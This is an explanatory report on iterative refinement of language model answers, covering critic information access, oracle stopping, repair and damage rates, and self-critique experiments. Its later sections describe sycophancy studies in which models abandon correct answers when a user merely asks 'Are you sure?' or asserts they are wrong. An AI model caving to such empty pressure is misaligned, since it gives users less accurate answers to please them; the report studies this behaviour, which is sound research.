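# Iterative refinement of language model answers: how the critic's access to information affects the gains

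## What is refinement with a critic, and what can a critic see?

Iterative refinement is a way of improving a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes a draft, receives written criticism of it and writes a new version. This cycle can repeat for as many rounds as the available computation allows. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, and only its input text changes between rounds.

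The *solver* is the model that writes the answer and revises it. The *critic* is whatever produces the feedback, which can be the same model under a different prompt, another model, or an ordinary program such as one that runs tests on code. Researchers have tried this setup on arithmetic, programming, question answering, summaries and translation, with conflicting results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that papers on "self-correction" often described quite different experiments. In some, the critic had the correct answer. In others it had a search engine or a code interpreter, or only the question and the draft.

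### The loop, step by step

Call the task x and the first draft y₀. In round t the critic reads the task and the current draft yₜ, together with any further information z that the system's designer supplies, and writes feedback fₜ. The solver then reads the task, its draft and the feedback, usually along with the history hₜ of earlier drafts and comments, and writes the revision yₜ₊₁:

fₜ = Critic(x, yₜ, z)

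yₜ₊₁ = Solver(x, yₜ, fₜ, hₜ)

When a language model fills a role, that step involves chance, so two runs from the same draft can produce different final answers. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation for tasks such as hitting an exact word count, where the critic is a program that lists every remaining violation. In other systems, z is empty.

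*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 was given a grade-school word problem. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of her guests will not turn up. She invites 16 friends, and bags cost 2 dollars each. How much will she spend?

- **Draft (y₀).** The model took away the four absent friends, multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, got nine bags and answered 18 dollars. It had applied the discount for absentees twice.
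- **Critique (f₀).** Told to review its answer and find problems, the model wrote that the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest was the mistake. It then recomputed: three quarters of 16 is 12 bags, which cost 24 dollars.
- **Revision (y₁).** The model answered 24 dollars, which is correct.

The diagnosis in the middle step is wrong. The figure of 0.75 is given in the problem, and the real error was the second reduction. The critique still led to a correct answer because it contained a new solution, which the model repeated almost word for word in its revision. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the critique was accurate. The instruction to find problems also implies that there are some. On a second problem, about the price of yogurt, the model's first answer of 75 dollars was right, but given the same instruction, it reported a mistake, and its attempted correction failed.

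A refinement loop needs a stopping rule. The most common one in the literature, according to *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), is a fixed number of rounds. Another common rule leaves the decision to the critic. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which the loop ends when the critic reports that the draft needs no refinement, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of how to allocate compute while answering, reports that a critic with this power frequently accepted the first draft, so most questions received one round of feedback and no revision. A critic therefore has two distinct outputs, a verdict that can decide whether there is another round and a comment that shapes the next revision.

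### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan and colleagues introduced the one-model version of the loop in 2023 as Self-Refine. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), one pre-trained model generates the first answer, gives feedback on it and refines it, with a different prompt for each step. The method needs no extra training data or fine-tuning.

Its first reported gains came on tasks such as dialogue, coding and constrained generation. In constrained generation, the model must write coherent text that includes all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The share of concepts covered rose from 44% to 67%, according to figures that Huang and colleagues reproduce from the original paper. The original gains on mathematical reasoning were negligible. This may be because a missing concept is easy to spot and can be added without disturbing the rest of the text, while finding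 a flaw in an argument can be as hard as solving the problem again. Later evidence on models that criticise their own reasoning has been mostly unfavourable.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extends the loop across whole attempts. After each failed attempt, a model writes a short lesson, and the solver reads up to three stored lessons before starting the task over.

### Sequential revision and parallel sampling

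Both methods are forms of *test-time scaling*, which spends more computation when a model answers, without changing its weights. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides such methods into sequential ones, where the model works on an earlier answer, and parallel ones, which draw several candidates and keep one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds internal scaling, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons within a single answer. A refinement loop is sequential because yₜ₊₁ depends on yₜ.

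In *parallel sampling*, the model receives the same prompt N times and writes each of the N drafts without seeing the others. A selection rule then picks one answer. *Self-consistency* picks the most common final answer. *Best-of-N* picks the answer with the highest score, which comes from a scoring model or from the solver's own estimate of its confidence.

Parallel sampling and revision fail in different ways. Parallel sampling succeeds only if at least one candidate is right and the selection rule then picks a right one, and Yang and colleagues write its success rate as the product of those two probabilities. Drawing more samples raises the first probability, but slowly on hard problems. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often requires exponentially more compute, and it therefore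 argues for putting more work into individual answers. Revision can in principle reach an answer that the solver would almost never produce on its first attempt, but it can also lose a correct answer the solver already had, as in the yogurt example.

When an agent acts in a live environment, by sending messages or changing files, it can't make four attempts and discard three. Yang and colleagues therefore had their agents draft several plans and execute only one. A separate question is whether a round of critique helps more than another sample with the same compute, which researchers usually test by comparing critique with self-consistency.

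### What a critic can see

Surveys tend to sort refinement methods by the source of the criticism. For example, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes criticism from the model itself, tools, peer models, stored experience and a search over candidates. This is a sensible way to catalogue designs, but it doesn't specify how much information each source adds. A peer model, for instance, may have access to the answer key or to nothing that the solver lacks.

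Each of the table's first seven rows covers one type of information, which a designer can give the critic or withhold independently of the others. The last two rows cover the critic's identity and what it may pass on.

| What varies | What it consists of | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The final result alone, such as "24 dollars" | Makes the verdict reliable; the critic must still find the error |
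| Reference solution | A full worked solution or a model text | Allows comparison step by step; easy for the solver to copy |
| Test results | Output from running a program, with any error messages | Shows that something fails, and often where, without supplying a fix |
| Original request | The task x in full, including any stated requirements | Lets the critic judge the draft against what the user asked for |
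| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text that the solver wrote before its final answer | Exposes the faulty step; may also carry the solver's mistake over to the critic |
| Conversation | Earlier messages, clarifications and abandoned ideas | Supplies context that the request lacks; may make the draft look more plausible than it is |
| Earlier rounds | Previous drafts and feedback | Reveals repeated errors and advice that has already failed |
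| Who the critic is | The solver's own model, another model, a separately trained model or a program | Sets the critic's skill and its blind spots |
| What it may pass on | A bare verdict, the place of the error, an explanation or the answer itself | Sets what the solver learns from the round |

An *informed critic* has access to *ground truth*, the information used to judge the final answer. The information in the first two rows always makes a critic informed, while test results only sometimes do. In the programming tasks of Yang and colleagues, the solver can run its code on a few public examples before submitting, and a separate set of hidden tests decides the grade. A critic that reports results on the public examples has no advantage over the solver, but one that reports results on the hidden tests gives the solver some of the information used for grading.

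The rows for the reasoning trace and the conversation distinguish a *fresh-context critic*, which runs in a new session and sees the draft without the text that led to it. This critic can be the same model as the solver. It can also be an informed critic, since a designer can include the answer key in the new session.

### Three variables that experiments confuse

Results on refinement are hard to compare because three things tend to move together: the critic's identity, the critic's information and the solver's information.

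*RefineBench* (2025) measured how often models produce answers that meet every criterion on a checklist. When Llama 3.1 70B revised its own answers unaided, its pass rate went from 4.7% to 4.6% over five turns. When the checklist was added to the same self-refinement set-up, the pass rate at the fifth turn was 43.6 percentage points higher. The critic was the same model in both runs, so its identity does not explain the difference. But that model was also the solver, so the comparison cannot show whether the checklist helped the critic find faults or helped the solver directly.

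More often, the critic's identity and its information change at once. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It got 16% of the instances right in one attempt, 2% when it acted as its own critic, and 38% when the critic was a program that answered only right or wrong. The program checks every connection, so its verdict is ground truth, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same gain from another language model that has to guess.

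Experimenters most easily overlook what information the solver has. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair when the solver writes the first draft without all the resources available later. If a system uses a search engine only while criticising, some of its gain may come from the search, which the solver could have done before writing anything. Prompts can hide the same imbalance. In the constrained-generation task from Self-Refine, the opening instruction did not clearly state that the text must include every concept, but the feedback did. When Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the opening instruction, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67% that the original paper had reported after refinement. Refining these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Strictly, *self-critique* means feedback from the solver's own model with no information that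 the solver lacked, so the original comparison did not test it.

Feedback also gives the solver new information. If it contains the answer, the solver can copy it instead of working it out, which is called *answer leakage*. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) measured how literal the copying can be by letting models revise with the reference text in view. Of DeepSeek's revised abstracts, 57% shared a run of eight words with the reference that appeared nowhere in the legitimate input, compared with 13% of drafts written without the reference. As expected, the revised outputs also scored higher on overlap with the reference.

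The solver's information also includes the earlier dialogue. Jiang and colleagues deleted it while keeping the current draft and the feedback the same. This changed how readily models stopped repeating a failed draft, but it did not reliably raise their final success.

### Oracle stopping

Access to ground truth is easy to miss because it need not appear in any message to the solver. In *oracle stopping*, something outside the solver compares each draft with ground truth and ends the loop as soon as the answer is correct. Whatever the critic writes, this rule prevents right answers from being revised, so the damage rate (the chance that a round turns a right answer into a wrong one) is zero by construction. It also gives extra attempts only to questions whose answers are still wrong.

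Huang and colleagues showed that oracle stopping, which ends correction once the answer matches the correct label, can raise accuracy even without a useful critic. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% in one attempt and 89.7% after two rounds of self-correction with oracle stopping. The researchers then kept the stopping rule but replaced the corrections with random guesses among the options not yet tried. On average, the first guess corrects one in four of the wrong answers and the second corrects one in three of those still wrong, which raises accuracy from 75.8% to about 81.9% and then to 87.9%. For GPT-4, random guessing reached 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for the model's own corrections. After four rounds, random guessing reaches 100% because every option has been tried. When GPT-3.5 corrected itself without access to the correct labels, its accuracy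 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two rounds.

Results are similar for questions without a list of options. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 5% of a hard set in one attempt. Stechly and colleagues sent it the same prompt up to 15 times, with no criticism and no memory of earlier tries, and stopped when a program accepted the answer. With this method, GPT-4 solved 28%. A majority vote over 15 answers solved 6%, so the gain came from the program's decision about when to stop.

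Oracle stopping is legitimate when users would have the same signal. Anyone can check whether an expression equals 24, and a programmer with a complete set of tests can stop when the code passes them. It is a problem when an experiment uses a signal that no user would have. *SVR* (2026), which trains a model to judge its own drafts, deliberately keeps the two cases apart. It builds each new prompt only from text that the model itself produced and, as a separate reference, runs a baseline that receives the true correctness label.

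The same method can fall under different cases in different tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Shinn and colleagues checked each answer against the answer key to decide when to end Reflexion's loop. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, one of their triggers for a new attempt was a crude rule that used no answer key. It applied when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions.

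## When does another round raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A round of refinement can correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. Accuracy rises if it corrects more answers than it spoils. That depends on the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, the fraction of right answers it spoils, and how many answers were right and wrong at the start of the round. When most answers are already right, a round can lower accuracy even if it spoils only a small fraction of them.

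### The recursion and its limit

Let Aₜ be the share of questions that the solver has right after t rounds, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. In the next round, the solver keeps a share 1 − d of its right answers and gains a share r of its wrong ones:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(1 − d) + (1 − Aₜ)r

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named both quantities in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. The *confidence level* is the chance that a right answer is still right after the round, 1 − d, and the *critique score* is the repair rate, r. The second name is slightly misleading, because the standard prompt just asked the question again and the model did not have to write any criticism.

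A year later Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assumed that both rates stay constant and applied the formula round after round. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − A)r = Ad. This gives the limit

A* = r/(r + d)

The starting accuracy does not appear in the limit. A solver that starts below A* improves, and one that starts above it gets worse. In both cases the remaining distance shrinks by the same factor every round:

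Aₜ = A* − (1 − r − d)ᵗ(A* − A₀)

If r and d add up to 0.1, about 35% of the initial distance to the accuracy limit is left after ten rounds. If they add up to 0.8, practically none is left. So a solver that rarely changes its answers approaches its limit slowly, whether the limit is good or bad.

The 2024 paper measured these rates for 11 models. The table shows four of those models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The last column is calculated from the measured rates using the formula above.

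| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one round | Repair rate | Damage rate | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9% | 92.4% | 14.5% | 0.6% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 58% |

GPT-4 Turbo repaired a larger share of its errors than Qwen2.5 7B did, yet it lost accuracy, because it started above its limit.

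A round raises accuracy only if r/d, the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate, is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy before the round. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises quickly with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a solver that repaired every error would lose accuracy if it damaged more than about 5% of its right answers.

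Two models tested by Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show this well. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B damaged 19% of its right answers and still gained 25.5 percentage points, since it started at only 17.4% and repaired 35% of its wrong answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus damaged just 2.5% and repaired 27%, but it went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216. (Zhang's token limit cut off about half of this model's first reasoning traces, so the figures may not hold for reasoning at full length.)

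The 2025 paper tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets, though not on every combination. The researchers estimated both rates from a single round, calculated the curve, and compared it with the accuracy measured over five actual rounds. In the published plots the two curves lie close together, and accuracy approaches the limit without passing it. The paper reports no error figure for the fit, so I would put more weight on a different test in the paper.

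The researchers set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and every run converged to about the same accuracy. All these experiments used self-correction without outside information, so they don't show whether the rates also hold steady with an external critic.

The prompt can change the accuracy limit. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its GSM8K answers, the repair rate rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the damage rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. The implied limit fell from 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates and left the limit almost unchanged. In the 2025 paper, the same model's accuracy fell round by round after the prompt "Are you sure?".

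### Splitting each rate into detection and revision

A wrong answer gets fixed only if the critic notices the error and the solver then replaces the answer with a right one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) measured these two steps separately for one pass of correction. Its critic is a program that checks chemical claims against databases and sends back the reference value when a check fails. For molecular formulas, the critic caught 82% of the wrong claims, and the solver corrected 97% of those. At those rates, the error rate should fall from 22% to 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%.

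The same split can go into the recursion. Suppose the critic flags wrong answers at rate s and right answers at rate f, and the solver retries only the flagged ones. A retry repairs a wrong answer at rate R and damages a right one at rate D. The capital letters describe the retry alone, while r and d describe the whole round:

r = sR and d = fD

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(1 − fD) + (1 − Aₜ)sR

A* = sR/(sR + fD)

Polat and colleagues' identity covers a single round. This report derives an extension to repeated rounds, but no experiment has tested that extension directly.

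In this example, the critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. The solver repairs 25% of the wrong answers it retries and damages 20% of the right ones. Then r = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and d = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the limit is 75%. The table shows the results of one round on 2,000 questions for two solvers with these rates but different starting accuracies.

| | Solver at 60% | Solver at 85% |
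|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 800 | 300 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 480 | 180 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 120 | 45 |
| Right answers | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Right answers flagged | 300 | 425 |
| Right answers damaged | 60 | 85 |
| Accuracy after the round | 63% | 83% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 61.5% | 29.8% |

After a second round, the weaker solver's accuracy is 65.4%. The critic is equally skilled with both solvers, but when the solver is already good, most of the answers the critic flags as wrong are correct.

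### When a flag is worth a retry

The last row of the table is the critic's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derived how high it must be. If the critic flags N answers with precision π and the solver replaces all of them, the number of right answers changes by

N(πR − (1 − π)D)

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. The total is positive only if

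π > D/(R + D)

In the worked example, the threshold is 0.2/0.45, or 44.4%. Precision is above the threshold at a solver accuracy of 60%, where it is 61.5%, and below it at 85%, where it is 29.8%. Precision would equal the threshold at exactly 75% accuracy, which is also the limit of the recursion.

Hegde tested the rule on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, which solved 367 of 1,319 GSM8K test questions on its first attempt. The critic was a trained classifier that looked for signs of error in the reasoning trace, such as false equations and unused quantities. It flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The retries corrected 58 of these wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones (D = 74.6%). These rates put the threshold at 85.9%, only slightly below the critic's precision, and the net gain was eight questions.

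Hegde also tried choosing between the old and new answers instead of always taking the new one. The choice relied on a program that changed one number in the question, computed the answer the trace's method would give, and checked whether the model gave that answer to the changed question. The best version raised accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.091).

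Better detection would have helped only modestly, because the obstacle was revising the wrong answers. With the same 540 retries and the same repair rate, a critic that never raised a false alarm would have added an estimated 66 correct answers, or five percentage points. About two thirds of the wrong traces contained no false equation, because the model had carried out a mistaken plan correctly, and only about 16% had a sound opening that a retry could keep. The rest needed a new solution to a question the model had just failed. A stronger model may make more local slips, which are easier to repair, so these rates may not apply to other systems, although the inequality does.

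*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for single answers. The method uses repeated verdicts from the critic to estimate the probability that the current draft is right, and stops once that probability reaches R/(R + D). Equivalently, it retries only when the probability of an error exceeds D/(R + D). The critic's mistakes do not change this threshold, but they make it harder to tell whether a draft has reached it.

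The boundary varied in their experiments from 95% in a favourable setting to 29% when they deliberately gave the solver a mismatched prompt. In a GSM8K test with such a prompt, five compulsory rounds cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. The stopping rule prevented this loss, ending at 72.2%, but did not measurably improve on making no repairs.

The rule also works for parts of an answer. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies it to financial questions whose answers must state several facts. A repair is worthwhile on average only if the share of facts missing from the draft is at least the damage rate divided by the sum of the recovery and damage rates. It may therefore be better to leave an answer with one small omission as it is.

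### Which access changes which rate

The critic's verdict determines s and f, while its comments and the solver's skill determine R and D. Giving the critic more information can improve s and f without changing R or D.

| What the designer changes | Rates affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Critic sees the correct answer but passes on only a verdict | s, f | s approaches 1 and f approaches 0 |
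| Critic passes on the answer or a reference solution | R, D | R rises, partly because the solver can copy |
| Critic sees test results | s, f, R | s depends on what the tests cover; error messages can raise R |
| Critic sees the full request | s, f | Fewer missed requirements and fewer false alarms |
| Critic sees the reasoning trace or conversation | s, f, R | Can help locate an error or make it look plausible |
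| A different model acts as critic | All four | Depends on its skill and on how the solver uses its comments |

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested the effect of a verdict alone by telling five models only whether their first answer to a four-option question was right. Compared with unaided reflection, this raised accuracy by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The verdicts were always correct, but the models differed widely in the share of wrong answers they then corrected. Guessing at random among the other three options would correct a third of them on average.

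In the chemistry experiments, the solver repaired between 80% and 97% of flagged errors when the program supplied a reference value. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector for formation energies, a measure of a material's stability, which flagged a value when repeated samples disagreed. Detection rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The new detector also flagged many correct values, and because it supplied no reference value, the solver often replaced one wrong number with another.

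For code, an error message can both show that an answer is wrong and help the model fix it. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, fed execution errors back to seven models for up to five attempts, and pass rates rose for all of them. Feedback helps more with some faults than others, because a crash points to a line, while a wrong output may show only that the algorithm fails somewhere. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, while logical errors persisted.

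Giving the solver more material can also make it break more correct answers. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by a Mistral model.

Oracle stopping sets f to zero, so D no longer matters and published results are easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 with oracle stopping, and Reitich notes that this gain must consist of exactly four repairs among the nine errors. Without oracle stopping, the score fell to 183, which is consistent with any number of repairs from zero to nine.

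### Why constant rates predict too much

With no damage, the limit becomes r/r = 1. The recursion reduces to

Aₜ = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ(1 − A₀)

and predicts that any solver with a positive repair rate will eventually answer everything correctly. If the critic in the worked example gave perfect verdicts, the solver at 60% would reach 97.7% after ten rounds. In practice, solvers level off short of perfection even when the critic's feedback is correct.

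One reason is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the solver's initial wrong answers have a 50% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The average repair rate in the first round is 25%, as in the example, and accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. But repairable answers now make up a smaller share of the wrong answers that remain, so the average repair rate falls to about 17% in the second round, and accuracy can never exceed 80%. One round of results isn't enough to tell this case from one in which every wrong answer has a 25% chance of repair.

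The average also falls even if no problem is strictly impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the analogous case of independent attempts. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged across a set of problems, that chance falls much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have success rates very close to zero.

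The other reason is that a solver may repeat itself. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of code repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found evidence of both effects. A failed draft was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed. Among the runs that never recovered, about 38% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the solver was given only the critique, and about 49% did when it was given the full history of earlier attempts.

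Successive rounds can produce fewer new solutions even when the repair rate is constant, because fewer wrong answers remain. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the contribution of each debugging attempt decays exponentially, and *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) uses such a curve to choose a cut-off. Such a decline means the repair rate is falling only if each round also repairs a smaller share of the remaining errors.

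The critic's rates can also change between rounds. Many loops stop revising an answer once the critic accepts it, whereas the recursion above checks every answer again in every round. If the loop stops checking accepted answers but the four rates from the worked example stay the same, final accuracy now depends on starting accuracy. By our calculation, the solver that starts at 60% ends at about 68%, and the one that starts at 85% ends at about 85%.

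Even this version assumes that the critic is equally reliable in later rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models acting as their own critics became less and less able to recognise the correct answers still being revised. Selection probably explains part of this, since the critic accepts the easily recognised correct answers in early rounds. A false-alarm rate measured on first drafts will then underestimate how often the critic rejects correct answers in later rounds.

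## Can a model improve an answer by criticising it alone?

Self-critique gives a model no new facts, so if accuracy rises, the model must have made better use of the information it already had, by checking a step it had skipped or trying another approach. Researchers reported such gains in early 2023, but by the end of that year other experiments had cast doubt on many of them. Newer models do better, mainly on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

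### Early gains, then losses

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints the original Self-Refine scores, which show that the method helped most with style and dialogue. On sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a text to express the opposite feeling, GPT-4's preference score rose from 3.8 to 36.2. On mathematical reasoning, no model gained more than 0.2 points.

Other researchers reported gains on reasoning. According to Huang and colleagues, a loop called RCI, developed by Kim and colleagues, improved results by about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonsenseQA, and Reflexion improved results on HotpotQA. Both methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

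Huang and colleagues mostly kept the earlier prompts but removed the answer key, so the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer. Each round required two extra calls. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full question sets and the other models on 200 random questions from each set.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
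| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every row in the table ends below its starting point, but some of the drops are tiny. GPT-4 Turbo ended with three fewer correct answers on one test and two fewer on the other, which could be chance. The table is better evidence that self-critique brought no gain than that it always did harm. The stopping rule made a large difference on HotpotQA, where GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% with oracle stopping but fell to 43% after two rounds without it, although that test had only 100 questions.

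To test whether bad prompt wording had caused the losses, the researchers tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. One told the model to assume that its answer could be either correct or incorrect. None of the prompts raised either model's accuracy above that of its first answers.

They also counted how answers changed. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. It changed its answers more often on CommonsenseQA, probably because the wrong options are all loosely related to the question and asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

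### A challenge with no content

If asking a model to find problems can make it abandon a correct answer, simply expressing doubt might do the same. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, a simulated user replied with one of five scripted challenges, and the model then confirmed or changed its answer. The experiment included 67,640 conversations across ten models and seven tasks, leaving out any model-task pairing in which the model's first answers barely beat chance.

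Across the different challenges, the models on average changed 46% of their answers and lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?", which asserts that the answer is wrong, and by 8.1 points after a plain "Are you sure?". The second figure is more relevant to self-critique because that question makes no claim about the answer.

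The models were more likely to change an answer if it was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, so its response to doubt gave some information about which answers were weak. But because GPT-4 was right 88% of the time to begin with, it would change about nine right answers and three or four wrong ones out of every 100, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

Recent experiments show the same imbalance in small models. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned right answers about 42% of the time under pushback, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. Part of that gap arises because a question has many wrong answers and only one right one. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied conversational question answering, found that neither empty challenges nor repeating the question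 corrected wrong answers, although the challenges did make some right answers wrong.

Larger models differ a great deal in whether they keep correct answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, and found that some gave up correct answers while others kept them. Accuracy on the first attempt did not explain the difference. Models trained to reason at length can also give up correct answers. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes reasoning models that did so, with phrases such as "let me reconsider", after simple questioning that gave them no new information.

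In the most careful version of the experiment, published in October 2026, Huang and Zhang (*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*) replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven frontier models and compared each with a control that omitted the line challenging the model's answer. On questions with a true answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. A single flip rate would not distinguish these behaviours. The models' ranking also changed almost completely depending on whether the user asserted the opposite answer or only expressed doubt. Susceptibility to an empty challenge therefore depends on the model and the wording, so a designer has to measure it for the model in use.

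### Locating an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find an error and whether they can repair one. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one trace, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and leaves "hypochlorite" out of the combined order at the fourth step. People found such errors easily, and on the four tasks with human annotators, the annotators agreed almost perfectly.

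The models had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct, and GPT-3.5 stayed below 15%. Prompting a model to check each step separately made it more likely to report errors in traces that had none. The researchers attribute this to the extra checks, each of which is another chance to raise a false alarm. A more thorough self-critic may therefore catch more errors and still lower accuracy.

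For the repair test, the researchers gave the model the true location of the error. The procedure, called backtracking, kept all the steps before the error, sampled replacements for the faulty step until one differed from the original, up to a limit of eight, and let the model finish from there. The model never read a criticism. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen step.

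| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Damaged, true location | Damaged, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

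Knowing the mistake's location raised the repair rate on every task and roughly doubled it on most. The paper's title still overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every task, and the random-location column suggests that part of the gain came from trying again. Damage occurs when a trace contains a mistake but still ends in the right answer, and the rewrite loses that answer. The damage rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 traces with right answers. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on the shuffled-objects task, the repair and damage rates would raise a solver with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%.

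A model criticising its own answer has to find the error without being told where it is. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three older models locate their own errors on harder GSM8K problems and then use those locations as hints. With the hints, GPT-3.5 repaired 26 of its 168 errors, down from 45 without them, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 19 of 148, down from 43. DeepSeek repaired eight of 30, up from five. This contradicts the paper's summary that hints hurt every model, though 30 errors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

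Li's results also show that a model can repair an error without first detecting it, because solving the problem again is sometimes enough. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as incorrect, yet it corrected 43 when told to verify its work and fix any mistakes. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as incorrect, but Li ran this test on wrong solutions only, so a model that labelled every solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

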